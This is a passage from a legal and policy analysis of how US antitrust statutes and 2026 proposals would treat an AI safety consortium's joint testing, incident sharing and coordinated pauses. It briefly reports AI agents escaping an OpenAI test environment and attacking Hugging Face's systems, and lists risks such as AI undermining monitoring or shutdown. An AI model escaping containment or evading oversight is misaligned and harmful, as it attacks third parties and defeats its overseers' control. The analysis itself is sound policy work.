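Before the pandemic, the Maritime Administration had long used section 708 for agreements with shipping companies to carry military cargo. The three recent uses involve industries where the government feared shortages.

| | Medical supplies | Nuclear fuel | Munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | FEMA | Energy Department | Department of War |
| President acted | March 27, 2020 | May 23, 2025 | June 11, 2026 |
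| Outcome | Agreement took effect August 17, 2020 | Updated agreement approved April 23, 2026 | No approved agreement reported by early October 2026 |

#### Medical supplies

Hospitals ran short of masks, gowns and ventilators in the spring of 2020. Manufacturers and distributors had information that could help the government find more, but competitors do not normally share some of that information. President Trump authorized the health and homeland security secretaries to arrange voluntary agreements. FEMA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, published a draft agreement on May 19 and held a public meeting two days later.

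According to the Congressional Research Service, the draft created a committee with a senior FEMA official as chair and members from other federal agencies, including the Justice Department. Private companies could join if they had substantial resources or expertise in making medical supplies. The chair could also invite outside experts.

Under the draft, members could share information about manufacturing, supply problems and future demand. They could also decide which supplies mattered most and cooperate in making, allocating and distributing them. FEMA could add other activities it considered necessary.

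Allocation is the most striking item on this list because competing distributors that privately decide which of them will supply which hospitals risk per se liability for dividing up a market. The research-venture law excludes market allocation altogether, but a section 708 agreement can permit it if the Attorney General finds that nothing less restrictive would work. Under FEMA's draft, companies could use the defense only for acts that the chair or another FEMA official oversaw and approved, and not for anything they did before joining or after leaving.

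The agreement took nearly five months to come into force, despite the emergency and the antitrust agencies' promise of quick answers. Its first plan of action, which covered protective equipment such as masks and gowns, followed in December 2020, after the worst of the early shortages had passed. Under the five-year rule, the agreement was due to expire in August 2025 unless the government renewed it.

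The agreement's effects are hard to isolate. It gave companies and officials a legal way to share information, but the government was also buying supplies, funding new production and ordering companies to put its contracts first. Nobody appears to have measured how much the agreement added.

According to the Congressional Research Service, some members of Congress doubted that FEMA was equipped to use the Act on its own or to coordinate other agencies. FEMA acknowledged that it might not have had enough properly trained staff, which may have confused the agencies it worked with. This is a serious weakness in a sponsor, because the companies' antitrust defense depends on the sponsor's supervision.

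#### Nuclear fuel

American nuclear power plants depend partly on imported enriched uranium. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to rebuild the domestic industry, and the department used section 708 to form a group of American nuclear companies that it calls the DPA Consortium. The department issued rules for the consortium in August.

In April 2026, the Justice Department announced in *Antitrust Division Approves Department of Energy Defense Production Act Consortium's Updated Voluntary Agreement* that the consortium's new agreement and plans of action had passed antitrust review. The agreement and plans cover the whole nuclear fuel supply chain: mining and milling uranium, converting and enriching it, making fuel, and recycling or reprocessing used fuel. Mondaq reports that companies can coordinate directly on building capacity at each stage.

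This coordination could be valuable because each stage depends on the others. A company might hesitate to build an enrichment plant without knowing that another will convert enough uranium to supply it, while the conversion company waits for the enrichment plant. If they can discuss their plans, both may invest. But competitors at the same stage could use similar discussions to limit construction and keep prices high, so the Justice Department and the FTC will monitor the consortium.

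The updated approval came eleven months after the President's order, but the consortium already had an approved earlier version of the agreement. When the department announced the approval, the assistant secretary for nuclear energy said he was "looking forward to rapid progress on near term goals". There is little evidence yet of how much fuel, if any, the cooperation has added. New mines and enrichment plants take years to build, so the lack of results after a few months does not show that the consortium has failed.

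#### Munitions

The war with Iran depleted American stocks of missiles and interceptors. On June 11, 2026, President Trump signed a determination that allows the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the Secretary of Defense, to arrange voluntary agreements with munitions companies. The Federal Register published it on June 17 as *Presidential Determination and Delegation of Authority Under Section 708* (2026).

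The President found that "systemic constraints in the munitions industrial base" might prevent the country from producing enough weapons. He cited limited production capacity, fragile supply chains and parts that take a long time to obtain. The text in the Federal Register (2026) delegates authority to make agreements but does not approve one, so the secretary must still complete the rest of the procedure.

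Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, used solid rocket motors, which propel many missiles, as an example of what competitors could discuss. The Pentagon had long worried about having too few suppliers, but now 10 to 12 companies wanted to make the motors. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential ‘collusion’ through Defense Production Act* reports that he hoped to bring them all into one room to improve their investment and production plans. Competitors could also discuss staffing, engineering, materials, electronics and the tests that new parts must pass before the military accepts them.

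The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026) quotes Cadenazzi as saying that companies could "essentially collude" under such an agreement, and that this kind of cooperation would normally be "problematic" in an open market. "Essentially collude" is too broad, because the companies could discuss only what the government had approved, with an official present and a record of the discussion. But he was right that some of these conversations would be dangerous without section 708. If a dozen competitors compare their production plans, they may decide that some of them should not enter the market.

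The munitions effort was slow even before the formal process began. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that Cadenazzi had been working on a voluntary agreement since about September 2025, some nine months before the President signed the determination. No approved agreement appears to have emerged by early October 2026.

### Has anyone tested the defense in court?

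Mondaq found no published decision on the defense, so companies do not know how courts would interpret its limits, such as the requirement of active supervision and the exception for companies that join an agreement in order to break antitrust law.

The lack of cases may mean that section 708 works, because plaintiffs have less reason to sue when the government has approved the conduct and the companies have transcripts to prove what they did. Few agreements have also been available to challenge in recent decades, and customers who benefit from extra supplies may have no loss to claim. The companies have sold masks, uranium and weapons in markets where the government was often a major customer, a regulator or both. An agreement that made private customers wait for a product would give more people a reason to test the defense in court.

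## Which activities of an AI safety consortium would each statute cover?

The research-venture law would cover most of the consortium's joint testing and much of its incident reporting. The standards law would protect a qualifying organization that writes the safety standard and certifies models, but it would not protect the developers. Only section 708 might protect developers that agree to delay their releases, but it was written to increase military supplies and may not cover such an agreement.

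| Activity | Research-venture law | Standards law | Section 708 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint testing and research | Covered, if the members sign a contract | Partly covered: the organization only, for tests that serve a standard | Covered if the government finds an agreement necessary |
| Incident reports | Partly covered: research and production information, without unneeded commercial details | Partly covered: the organization only, for reports that serve a standard | Covered if approved, with an official at every meeting |
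| Standard and certification | Partly covered: the research behind the standard | Covered for a qualifying organization; members excluded | Covered if approved, but necessity is hard to show |
| Agreed delay of releases | Excluded for members' own models | Partly covered: the organization that writes the rule, not the companies that agree to obey it | Disputed: depends on the meaning of "national defense" |
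| Joint refusal to deal | Excluded, though members may keep joint results from outsiders | Partly covered: the organization's refusal to certify, not the members' refusal to deal | Possible under the text, but approval is unlikely |

An excluded activity is not necessarily illegal, but the members would have to defend it under ordinary antitrust law and would owe treble damages if they lost.

### Joint testing and research

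In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic carried out joint testing in which each company ran its own internal evaluations on the other's public models (Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). One aim was to show that leading developers could work together on safety.

The research-venture law would probably cover such an exercise. Its purpose (A) includes experiments and the systematic study of facts, which fairly describes giving a model a set of tasks and recording what it does. Felstead relies on purpose (C), which includes testing experimental models and prototypes. That fits a model still in development, but a product that millions of people already use is hard to call experimental. Purpose (E) does not help, because each company had built its models separately.

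The companies should also put their arrangement in writing. The definition of a joint venture seems to include informal cooperation, but Felstead points out that the guarantee of the rule of reason protects only people making or performing a contract. Engineers who swap test results as a favor might therefore have no protection. The limit on damages also requires a written agreement.

Tests of unreleased models would be more useful for safety than tests of released ones, but they carry more antitrust risk. A developer that tests a rival's next model may learn how good it is and roughly when it will go on sale, and could change its own prices or plans in response. Under section 2(b)(1) and (5) of the law, members can exchange information about marketing and production outside the venture only if the venture reasonably requires it. Testers need access to the model and a deadline, but not the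 price or launch date, and members can keep the testers apart from product staff.

Members might also pool computing power or build a model together solely for safety experiments. The law allows shared facilities, and purpose (C) fits an experimental model well. Members could also divide the research, with one company studying biological risks and another studying cyberattacks. The law does not cover agreements to divide customers. Felstead gives the example of two developers that agree to specialize, one in products for businesses and the other in products for consumers. Section 2(b)(4) excludes that agreement even if its purpose is to avoid duplicated work.

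The standards law is less useful here because it covers testing only when an organization is developing or applying a standard. Section 708 could cover any of these tests, but the Attorney General would first have to find that nothing less anticompetitive would achieve the purpose. That finding would be difficult to justify for released models, which OpenAI and Anthropic tested without a government agreement. It would be easier to justify for unreleased models, especially if the testers needed classified information about weapons or cyberattacks.

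### Incident reports

Purpose (F) of the research-venture law covers exchanging and analyzing "research or production information". How much of an incident report qualifies depends on what the report contains.

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped an OpenAI test environment. Holland & Knight reports that hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI then paused work on its next model. If OpenAI had told a consortium how the agents escaped, its explanation would have been research information that other members could have used to secure their own tests.

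Privately sharing news of the pause, by contrast, would probably fall outside the law, because a rival does not need it to repair a weakness in its testing environment. A rival that knows OpenAI's next model will be late can take longer over its own, or charge more in the meantime. OpenAI announced its pause publicly, which largely removes the problem.

The law is also an awkward fit for attacks on a company's ordinary systems. An attempt to break into a developer's email, for example, may reveal nothing about research or production. The separate exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act suits such threats better.

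A standards organization could collect incident reports to improve its standard, and the standards law would protect the organization but not the companies that sent the reports.

Under section 708, the members could report incidents to one another through an approved plan of action, but the rules for meetings could slow urgent reports. The government must know about each meeting in advance, and a federal employee must attend. Section 708 does not define a meeting, so it is unclear whether an urgent message to four competitors would count as one. A plan could avoid the question by having members send urgent reports to a government office that is always staffed, which would then warn the other members.

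### The safety standard

The standards law would leave the five developers exposed to treble damages over the standard, but they could protect part of the work by filing as a research venture. The filing would cover experiments to find out which tests detect dangerous capabilities, but not a promise by the members to sell only certified models, because section 2(b)(2) excludes agreements that restrict what members market or provide. The members might argue that certification is a service their venture produces under purpose (D). This argument could work for certifying their own models, since members may distribute among themselves what their venture produces, but it would be harder to extend to certifying outsiders' models.

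The developers would therefore do better to carry out the research as a joint venture and let an established standards organization write the standard. They would have trouble using section 708 for the standard, because private organizations regularly write safety standards without a government-approved agreement.

### How a coordinated pause would work

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, two AI governance researchers, proposed a detailed scheme for a coordinated pause. Felstead describes its five steps:

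1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing or deploying similar models. It also does not publish related research.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure and take the same precautions with their own similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability, and the developers put safeguards in place.
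5. The developers resume work only if they meet certain safety thresholds.

Suppose a test shows that one member's new model can plan an attack on a power grid. That member stops work on the model, and the other four stop work on comparable models, even if nobody has yet found the same ability in them. This prevents rivals from gaining an advantage over the developer that found the danger, but one company's test result also keeps four other companies' products off the market.

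Dario Amodei's September 2026 proposal could go further. Holland & Knight notes that developers might agree to limit how much computing power they use for training, how they structure training, or how far they use AI to improve AI. Such limits could apply when no model has failed a test, so a court would find it harder to see them as a response to a particular danger.

### How the risk rises with commitment

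Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme. Felstead finds that antitrust risk depends largely on how firmly the developers commit to one another.

In the voluntary version, developers make no commitment and pause only in response to public pressure. Felstead sees little antitrust risk because section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, but he also doubts that this version would work. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but Felstead notes that no developer paused. None could be confident that its rivals would pause too.

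A voluntary promise can also develop into an agreement. OpenAI's charter commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AI with human-level abilities before OpenAI does. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the rival would have to accept its help, and the charter provides for "case-by-case agreements". Felstead thinks such an agreement could be an illegal output restriction, depending on its terms.

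In the second version, developers sign a contract promising to have an outside organization test their models, to notify one another of failures and to pause when a model fails. Felstead considers the antitrust risk high because competitors would be agreeing to limit research and supply, and a court could treat the contract as illegal per se.

In the third version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, promising to pause if the auditor reports that its own model or another developer's has failed. Felstead finds this more defensible, especially if the auditor is independent and has no discretion over the results. The developers could then argue for the rule of reason. But he recognizes that the promises together still restrict output.

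Separate contracts may not offer much protection. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent the same demands to eight film distributors in a letter that named all of them. The Supreme Court upheld a finding that the distributors had agreed with one another, because each knew that the plan required the others to take part. A developer that signs with a shared auditor would also know that the plan required its rivals to take part, since it would have little reason to promise to pause if a rival failed unless that rival had made a similar promise.

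The remaining version is a pause required by law. Companies that obey such a law are not conspiring, so Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution, although he thinks Congress is unlikely to act soon.

Developers that want an effective pause before such a law passes would therefore need a safe harbor for the contract or the shared auditor.

### Why the research-venture law excludes a pause

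The research-venture law could cover the tests that trigger a pause, the exchange of results and the investigation that follows. It excludes the restrictions that would make the pause effective:

- An agreement to delay a release restricts the marketing or provision of a member's product, which section 2(b)(2) excludes.
- An agreement to stop developing a model restricts a member's other research. Section 2(b)(3) permits this only if it is reasonably required to stop someone from misusing confidential information. If a court considered training to be production, section 2(b)(6) would exclude the agreement without even that exception.
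- An agreement to withhold a member's own research restricts the sharing of work done outside the venture, which section 2(b)(3) also excludes unless the same condition is met.

A pause clearly falls within paragraphs (2), (3) and (6) of section 2(b), which contain no general exception for necessity. Section 2(b)(8), the general exclusion for other restrictions on members, permits restrictions that the venture reasonably requires, but it excepts matters that those three paragraphs govern. Members therefore could not use that permission to argue that the venture needs a pause because testing for dangers is pointless unless they also promise to act on the results.

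The law would be more useful in two situations. If the members discovered a dangerous technique through their joint research, they could agree to keep it secret, because Congress allowed ventures to operate on a proprietary basis. They could also stop work on a joint model, because the restrictions on research and production concern what members do outside the venture. Neither step would delay the models that members sell separately.

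Filing a notification would not change this result. Five developers could limit their damages for a joint test and still owe treble damages for the delay that followed. A plaintiff could also use the test records to show when each developer learned of the danger and what it then promised to do.

### A standard that forbids release

A standards organization might publish a standard that developers should not release a model until it passes certain tests. The standards law does not exclude restrictions on output, so a qualifying organization has a good argument that the law covers its work, as long as the standard remains voluntary.

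A plaintiff could reply that a rule about when to sell a product is not a technical standard. The organization could reduce this risk by specifying what a safe model must be able to resist and leaving each developer to decide when to release its models.

The companies that agree to obey the standard have much less protection. The definition of "standards development activity" covers actions "taken by a standards development organization", which do not include a promise between developers. Even if the organization arranged the promise, section 4(e) would leave the developers' liability unchanged. The law could therefore protect an organization for writing "do not release" while its largest members faced treble damages for promising one another to comply.

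A developer can still adopt the standard by itself. If customers or insurers demand certification, all five developers may decide separately to wait until their models pass. Their decisions would involve no agreement, but a developer under financial pressure might stop waiting.

Felstead raises the possibility that a shared auditor could serve as a standards organization. The auditor would have to let affected groups help develop its tests without letting AI developers dominate, which would be a considerable change for a company that works under private contracts. Qualifying as a standards organization would protect only the auditor, and a plaintiff seeking damages would probably prefer to sue the developers.

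### Could section 708 cover a pause?

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act does not list any excluded conduct, so an approved agreement could include delaying releases. The section also provides for plans of action, which would suit the Alaga and Schuett scheme. Felstead quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A plan could do this by naming the tests, the failing scores, the officials who confirm a failure and the conditions for resuming work.

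The difficulty is whether an agreement to supply less can "help provide for the national defense", which is the purpose that section 708 requires.

On a narrow reading, section 708 of the Defense Production Act does not cover an agreement among competitors to hold back their products. The section's heading still refers to preparedness programs and the "expansion of production capacity and supply". FEMA describes its 2020 agreement with medical suppliers as a way "to provide resources", and the government used the section in 2025 and 2026 to obtain more nuclear fuel and weapons. Courts also interpret antitrust exemptions narrowly, and a judge might expect clear language from Congress before exempting such an agreement.

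On the broader reading, section 708 covers any agreement that helps defend the country, whether or not it increases supply. The best evidence is the 2009 amendment, in which Congress deleted references to preparedness programs and the expansion of production from the section's statement of purpose. Courts usually assume that Congress intends to change a law's meaning when it removes a limit, and they do not use a heading to restore a limit that the text no longer contains.

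The structure of the Act also supports this reading. The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* lists the expansion of production as a separate part of the Act, with its own loans and purchases. Congress put Section 708 in the general provisions rather than with these measures, which are meant only to increase supply.

Section 708 has an early precedent for an agreement to supply less. In 1951 banks and other lenders used it to agree to limit loans that did not serve the defense effort. According to the U.S. Code, Congress prohibited new credit agreements under the section after June 1952 but repealed the ban in 1969. The precedent is helpful but not decisive, because in 1951 the section was worded differently and the Act included credit controls to fight inflation.

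President Biden connected AI safety with national defense in 2023, when he invoked the Act to require AI companies to share safety test results with the government, according to the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). His order used a power to demand information rather than section 708, and President Trump repealed it in 2025.

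The broader reading fits the current text better, but some pauses would be easier to justify under it than others. If a new model could find serious flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power plants, the members could agree to delay it and similar models for 60 days while the operators repair their systems. The Act's definition of national defense includes the protection of critical infrastructure, so this agreement would have an obvious defensive purpose. A general agreement to slow AI research until society is ready would be much harder to justify under the Act.

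A short delay would also be more likely to satisfy the Attorney General. The consortium would still need a good reason for stopping all five members. Officials might ask why the developer of the dangerous model could not wait alone, or why the members could not release their models without the dangerous ability.

If a customer sued and the court adopted the narrow reading instead of the government's, the developers could lose their defense to a claim for treble damages, even though they had done exactly what officials approved. Congress could remove this uncertainty by stating that section 708 covers agreements to delay dangerous technology.

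Timing is another problem, because a developer may release a new model in less time than the medical supplies agreement took to come into force. The government would therefore have to approve the agreement and its tests before anyone found a dangerous model, so that a failed test could start the pause immediately.

Section 708 itself would not make a reluctant member delay releasing a model. If an AI agreement had the same withdrawal rule as the nuclear agreement, a developer could leave and release its model. The remaining members would keep their antitrust defense for the time they had waited, but they would lose the assurance that the others would wait too, which had made waiting worthwhile. Without an emergency, they might also face contract claims from customers they had promised the delayed models.

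### Blocking a competitor

A consortium might try to enforce its standard by refusing to deal with a developer that ignores it. Some leading AI companies also sell cloud computing, and they could agree not to rent it to that developer. Others could agree not to license their technology to the developer. If the developer could not get computing power elsewhere, it might have to leave the market.

The research-venture law excludes both agreements. Section 2(b)(2) deals with restrictions on what members provide, which would include cloud services, and section 2(b)(3) deals with licenses for technology developed outside the venture. Members can, however, keep the results of their joint work from outsiders and expel a member that breaks the venture's rules, although the expelled member could challenge the expulsion under the rule of reason.

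The standards law would separate the organization's conduct from its members' in much the same way. If the gas association in *Radiant Burners* qualified, it could now invoke the law for refusing to give the burner its seal of approval, because certification is part of standards development. The utilities still could not invoke it for refusing to supply gas. Nor could AI developers that jointly cut off an uncertified competitor.

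Section 708 does not expressly rule out a joint refusal to deal, but approval would be difficult because the Attorney General and the FTC must watch for agreements that strengthen monopolies or injure small businesses. If a company outside the consortium has a model dangerous enough to justify cutting off its computing power, officials can reasonably ask why the government should leave that decision to the company's competitors. The company would also argue that the members had acted "for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws", and the members would lose their defense if the company proved this.

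The members would have a better case for acting against a fellow member that broke an approved pause, since that company would have accepted the rules in advance. They could limit the penalty to expulsion and loss of access to joint research. The company could still sell its model, so these measures would harm competition less than a block would, but they might not stop a profitable release.

### Foreign law and foreign members

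None of the three statutes protects a company from foreign competition law, and the leading developers sell their models around the world. The European Union can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue for an agreement that restricts competition in Europe, even one made in California.

This is a particular problem for a pause. Releasing the delayed models in Europe would defeat the purpose, so five developers seeking American approval would have to delay them everywhere and satisfy foreign authorities as well.

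Felstead suggests researchers look at exemptions that the European Commission and Australia's competition regulator can grant to whole classes of agreements. The EU already has one for joint research, but competitors can use it only if their combined market share is no more than 25 percent, and it generally does not allow them to limit output. Leading AI developers would therefore need a new exemption.

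Foreign membership is a separate difficulty. Anthropic's conditions for a pause require the participation of leading developers "in multiple countries", each able to verify that the others have stopped. A foreign company can join an American research venture, and the standards law covers international organizations. Section 708 does not expressly exclude foreign companies, but its purpose is American national defense, and the Energy Department opened its nuclear agreement only to American companies. A president would probably be even less willing to let a Chinese AI developer attend meetings about dangerous capabilities.

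Leaving that developer out could make the pause less safe. Felstead reports that Anthropic warns a slowdown could do harm if it lets less cautious developers catch up.

### Why a developer might avoid section 708

A section 708 agreement depends on the administration's support throughout, and it lets officials access members' records. Anthropic has recent reasons to be wary of giving the government that much influence.

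In early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic open its technology to unrestricted military use or risk losing its government contract. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had objected to uses such as fully autonomous armed drones and mass surveillance. The Associated Press reported that defense officials also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which could have forced the company to adapt its model without its built-in safety limits. Joel Dodge, an industrial policy expert at Vanderbilt University, said the government had never used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe.

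Anthropic refused. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) describe the threat as probably the most expansive attempt at AI regulation by any American government. Officials then carried out another threat by designating the company a supply chain risk. In late March, a federal district court issued a preliminary injunction against the government, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026).

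Hegseth is also the official President Trump authorized to arrange the munitions agreements (Edwards, 2026, *Michael Cadenazzi*). A president could choose the same official to sponsor an AI agreement, and Anthropic would then have to show its safety records to the department that had tried to remove its safety limits.

A developer might also worry that seeking a section 708 agreement could weaken its position in a later dispute. To obtain one, developers would have to support the argument that their safety work is a matter of national defense. Officials could quote that argument the next time they wanted to use the Act's compulsory powers.

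A developer that stayed out of section 708 would still be subject to those powers, because the government can invoke them whether or not a company has joined a voluntary agreement. The choice of sponsor may matter more. Developers could lobby for the energy or commerce secretary, either of whom could legally take the role, and ask for a written limit on how other agencies may use their records. They would still depend on the administration to keep that promise and the next one to renew it.

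## What do the AI exemptions proposed in 2026 take from earlier statutes?

Members of Congress made two proposals in 2026 to exempt some AI safety cooperation from antitrust law. Both take much of their wording from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that warn one another about cyber threats. The proposals would also protect competitors that coordinate a delay of AI models. Companies would only have to send the government a confidential letter before a delay, whereas section 708 of the Defense Production Act requires government approval. Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026.

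### The 2015 cybersecurity exemption

The 2015 Act lets companies exchange information about threats and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. They can, for example, describe a flaw in widely used software or share a program that blocks an attack. They can also help one another prevent, investigate or limit an attack. They don't have to sign a contract, file anything or wait for approval, so a bank that discovers how hackers got past its login system can quickly warn other banks.

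Congress also specified that the Act does not permit companies to fix prices, divide or monopolize a market, or organize a boycott. Nor does it permit them to exchange prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition. Two banks can therefore share information about an attack, but not about the mortgage rates they plan to offer.

Felstead thinks the argument that the Act already covers some of the research AI developers might share has some merit but is too uncertain to rely on. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, OpenAI could have told its rivals which software flaws the agents had exploited, because that information describes a cyber threat. The same reasoning does not apply to a test showing that a model can help someone make a nerve agent, because that danger, though serious, does not threaten a computer system.

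### Is the 2015 Act still in force?

The Act is in force until December 11, 2026. Congress originally gave it ten years, until September 30, 2025, and has since renewed it only for short periods. It has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the current date comes from a temporary spending bill. That bill, now law, also extended most of the Defense Production Act to the same date.

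A longer renewal depends on the annual defense bill. Section 1706 of the House-passed version would extend the Act through 2035, and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations have asked negotiators to keep that section. MeriTalk also reported that negotiators left a renewal out of the previous year's defense bill. Congressional leaders were discussing another temporary spending law, to last until late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*. Such a law could extend the Act again.

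If the 2015 Act lapses, companies keep their protection for what they shared while it was in force, but not for new exchanges. The AI proposals borrow their definitions of "antitrust laws" and "non-Federal entity" from the Act, so a lapse could also create legal uncertainty for them. A court would probably use the definitions as they stood when Congress passed the AI exemption, but a plaintiff could argue that they had expired. Congress could avoid this dispute by writing the definitions into the exemption itself.

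### The two AI proposals

In June 2026, Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed adding an AI exemption to the House defense bill through his *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Five weeks later, Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*.

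The two texts share most of their language. Each has an information provision, which lets companies share information and help one another with AI risks, and a delay provision, which deals with agreements to delay AI.

The information provision follows the 2015 Act closely. It protects "information or assistance" that companies exchange in good faith about certain AI risks. Assistance includes software, hardware, data, staff and other resources, so developers could lend one another engineers and computing power or give a rival's testers access to an unreleased model. This would cover nearly all of the imagined consortium's joint testing and incident reporting. Members would not need the written contract that the research-venture law requires, and they could test finished products as freely as prototypes.

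Latta and Schiff and Banks copied most of the 2015 Act's list of prohibited conduct into their information provisions but left out customer lists and plans for future competition. This omission matters more for AI developers than for banks fighting hackers, because a developer's most sensitive plan is often the date of its next release. A developer could argue that it may tell its rivals the date whenever the date has some connection with a safety risk. It would still have to prove that it shared the date for a security purpose, which would be difficult if the rivals' testers did not need to know it.

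### Which dangers count?

Both proposals apply only to "covered" AI security risks. These are the potential for AI to do any of six things:

- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, badly enough to have a significant effect on security, health or safety;
- substantially reduce the ability of developers, users or officials to monitor, restrict or shut down the AI;
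- improve AI autonomously in a way that creates a risk of one of the other dangers;
- fall into the hands of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or be developed by one of them, in a way that seriously threatens national security;
- be vulnerable to theft, tampering or misuse that creates one of the other dangers or benefits one of those four countries.

The two lists differ slightly. Latta's includes infrastructure failures that harm "national economic security", which might cover the collapse of a payment system. Schiff and Banks's omits that phrase. It covers self-improving AI only if the AI creates a "substantial" risk of another danger, while Latta's requires only a "reasonable" risk. It also adds AI that one of the four countries has "distilled", meaning trained on the answers of an American model.

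Potential risks count, so developers would not have to wait for a model to fail a test. The provision on self-improvement could cover limits on using AI to build better AI, one of the measures developers might adopt under Dario Amodei's September proposal. An agreement to slow AI down to protect jobs would not qualify, nor would one to reduce misinformation.

### Permission to delay

The delay provision is unlike anything in the 2015 Act. It covers "delaying or otherwise limiting" the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. That includes every step of the pause that Alaga and Schuett proposed, even the restrictions on members' own models that the research-venture law excludes.

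However, the two proposals protect different conduct. The Schiff and Banks proposal covers companies that "coordinate or enter into agreements" to reduce a risk by delaying AI, while Latta's covers companies that exchange information or assistance for the purpose of "coordinating strategies" to reduce a risk in that way.

If five developers met, agreed to delay their next models for 60 days, and did so, the Schiff-Banks wording would cover both the meeting and the agreement. Latta's wording, read literally, would cover only what the developers told one another at the meeting. That protection would be of little use, because a customer who lost money from the delay would sue over the agreement and the delay, not the conversation.

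The developers could reply that the Latta bill also requires them to notify the government of "the scope of the proposed restriction", which would make little sense if Congress meant to leave the restriction itself illegal. The argument is reasonable, but a cautious lawyer would not want to risk treble damages by relying on it. The Schiff-Banks wording largely removes the problem.

### A confidential letter to the government

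Before they begin a delay, the companies must give the government written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The word "specific" suggests that a single notice could not cover every danger a consortium might find, so it would probably need a new notice for each delay. Companies that only exchange information do not have to notify anyone.

Under Latta's amendment, the letter goes to the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission. Schiff and Banks would send it only to the Assistant Attorney General who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, so the FTC might not learn about a delay. Neither proposal requires sending a copy to an agency with technical knowledge of AI. If a letter concerned a model's ability to design a virus, for example, the antitrust lawyers who received it would need outside help to judge whether the danger was real.

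The companies do not have to wait for a reply to their letter, so they could stop their releases the same day they send it. This is a large advantage over the slow approval process of section 708, but it also means that no official has to check beforehand whether the danger is real or whether a shorter delay would be enough. The companies do not have to give an end date, unless a court regards the length of the delay as part of its scope, and they do not have to report later on what they found.

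Both proposals exempt the letter from the Freedom of Information Act and forbid officials to release it, so the public would learn nothing from it. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of a dangerous capability could help someone exploit it. But a research venture also keeps its technical details confidential, while the government publishes its members' names and a general description of their work. Under the AI proposals, customers would see only that five new models were late. They might never suspect an agreement, and so would not sue over it.

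The secrecy rules also leave unclear whether a developer can use its own letter in court. On the most natural reading of both texts, officials may use the letter "solely" to seek an injunction. But the rule restricts use of the information without mentioning officials, so it could also apply to a developer that has to show it sent the letter when a customer sues it for damages. A court would probably let the developer use its own copy, because otherwise the exemption would fail in the cases where companies need it most. Congress could clarify this by adding one sentence.

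### What would companies have to prove?

Like the 2015 Act, both proposals begin by stating that the conduct does not violate the antitrust laws. Both then make the exemption an affirmative defense, so the companies must prove that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. Questions of motive usually depend on emails and testimony, so a court could rarely dismiss a case at the start.

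Despite the word "exclusive", Schiff and Banks allow other purposes as long as they make up no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action, probably because the drafters recognized that companies rarely do anything for a single reason. But neither text gives a way to measure what is insubstantial, and a pause will nearly always help someone commercially. If one of the five developers is three months behind the others and its chief executive tells the board that the pause will let the company catch up, a customer's lawyer will show the jury that remark. The company would have to prove that catching up was a side effect and not a reason for agreeing.

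Latta's test for the other purposes is how companies use the information or assistance. A developer that entered an exchange honestly might therefore lose its defense if its product team later used what the testers had learned.

Both proposals try to prevent that kind of misuse. A company that receives information or help must use it for a security purpose and have "reasonable internal controls" that limit other uses, such as a rule separating testers from product staff. The condition applies to each recipient separately, so the others should keep their protection if one member is careless.

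The AI proposals do not require companies to prove that their delay was necessary or made anyone safer. A consortium that honestly but foolishly held back its models for two years could satisfy them, but would be unlikely to pass the Attorney General's review under section 708.

The defense is all or nothing, as it is under section 708, because neither proposal limits damages for companies that fail to prove it. Companies in a section 708 agreement can support their defense with official approval and transcripts, but developers relying on the AI proposals would have to create their own evidence, preferably before the delay began.

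The proposals also cover only antitrust claims. A customer promised early access to a model could still sue the developer for breach of contract. Section 708 provides a defense to such claims in an emergency.

State antitrust law is another possible gap. The 2015 Act's definition of antitrust laws includes a state law only as far as it is consistent with federal law. A plaintiff could argue that a stricter state law is inconsistent, so the exemption does not apply to it. Latta uses the definition unchanged. Schiff and Banks add that such laws "are consistent to the extent they do not conflict". A state law that prohibits more than federal antitrust law does not obviously conflict with it, so this addition should make it harder for plaintiffs to avoid the exemption by suing under state law.

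### When could the government stop a delay?

Officials do not approve a delay in advance, so the main way they can protect the public is to ask a court for an injunction. The two proposals differ most on this point.

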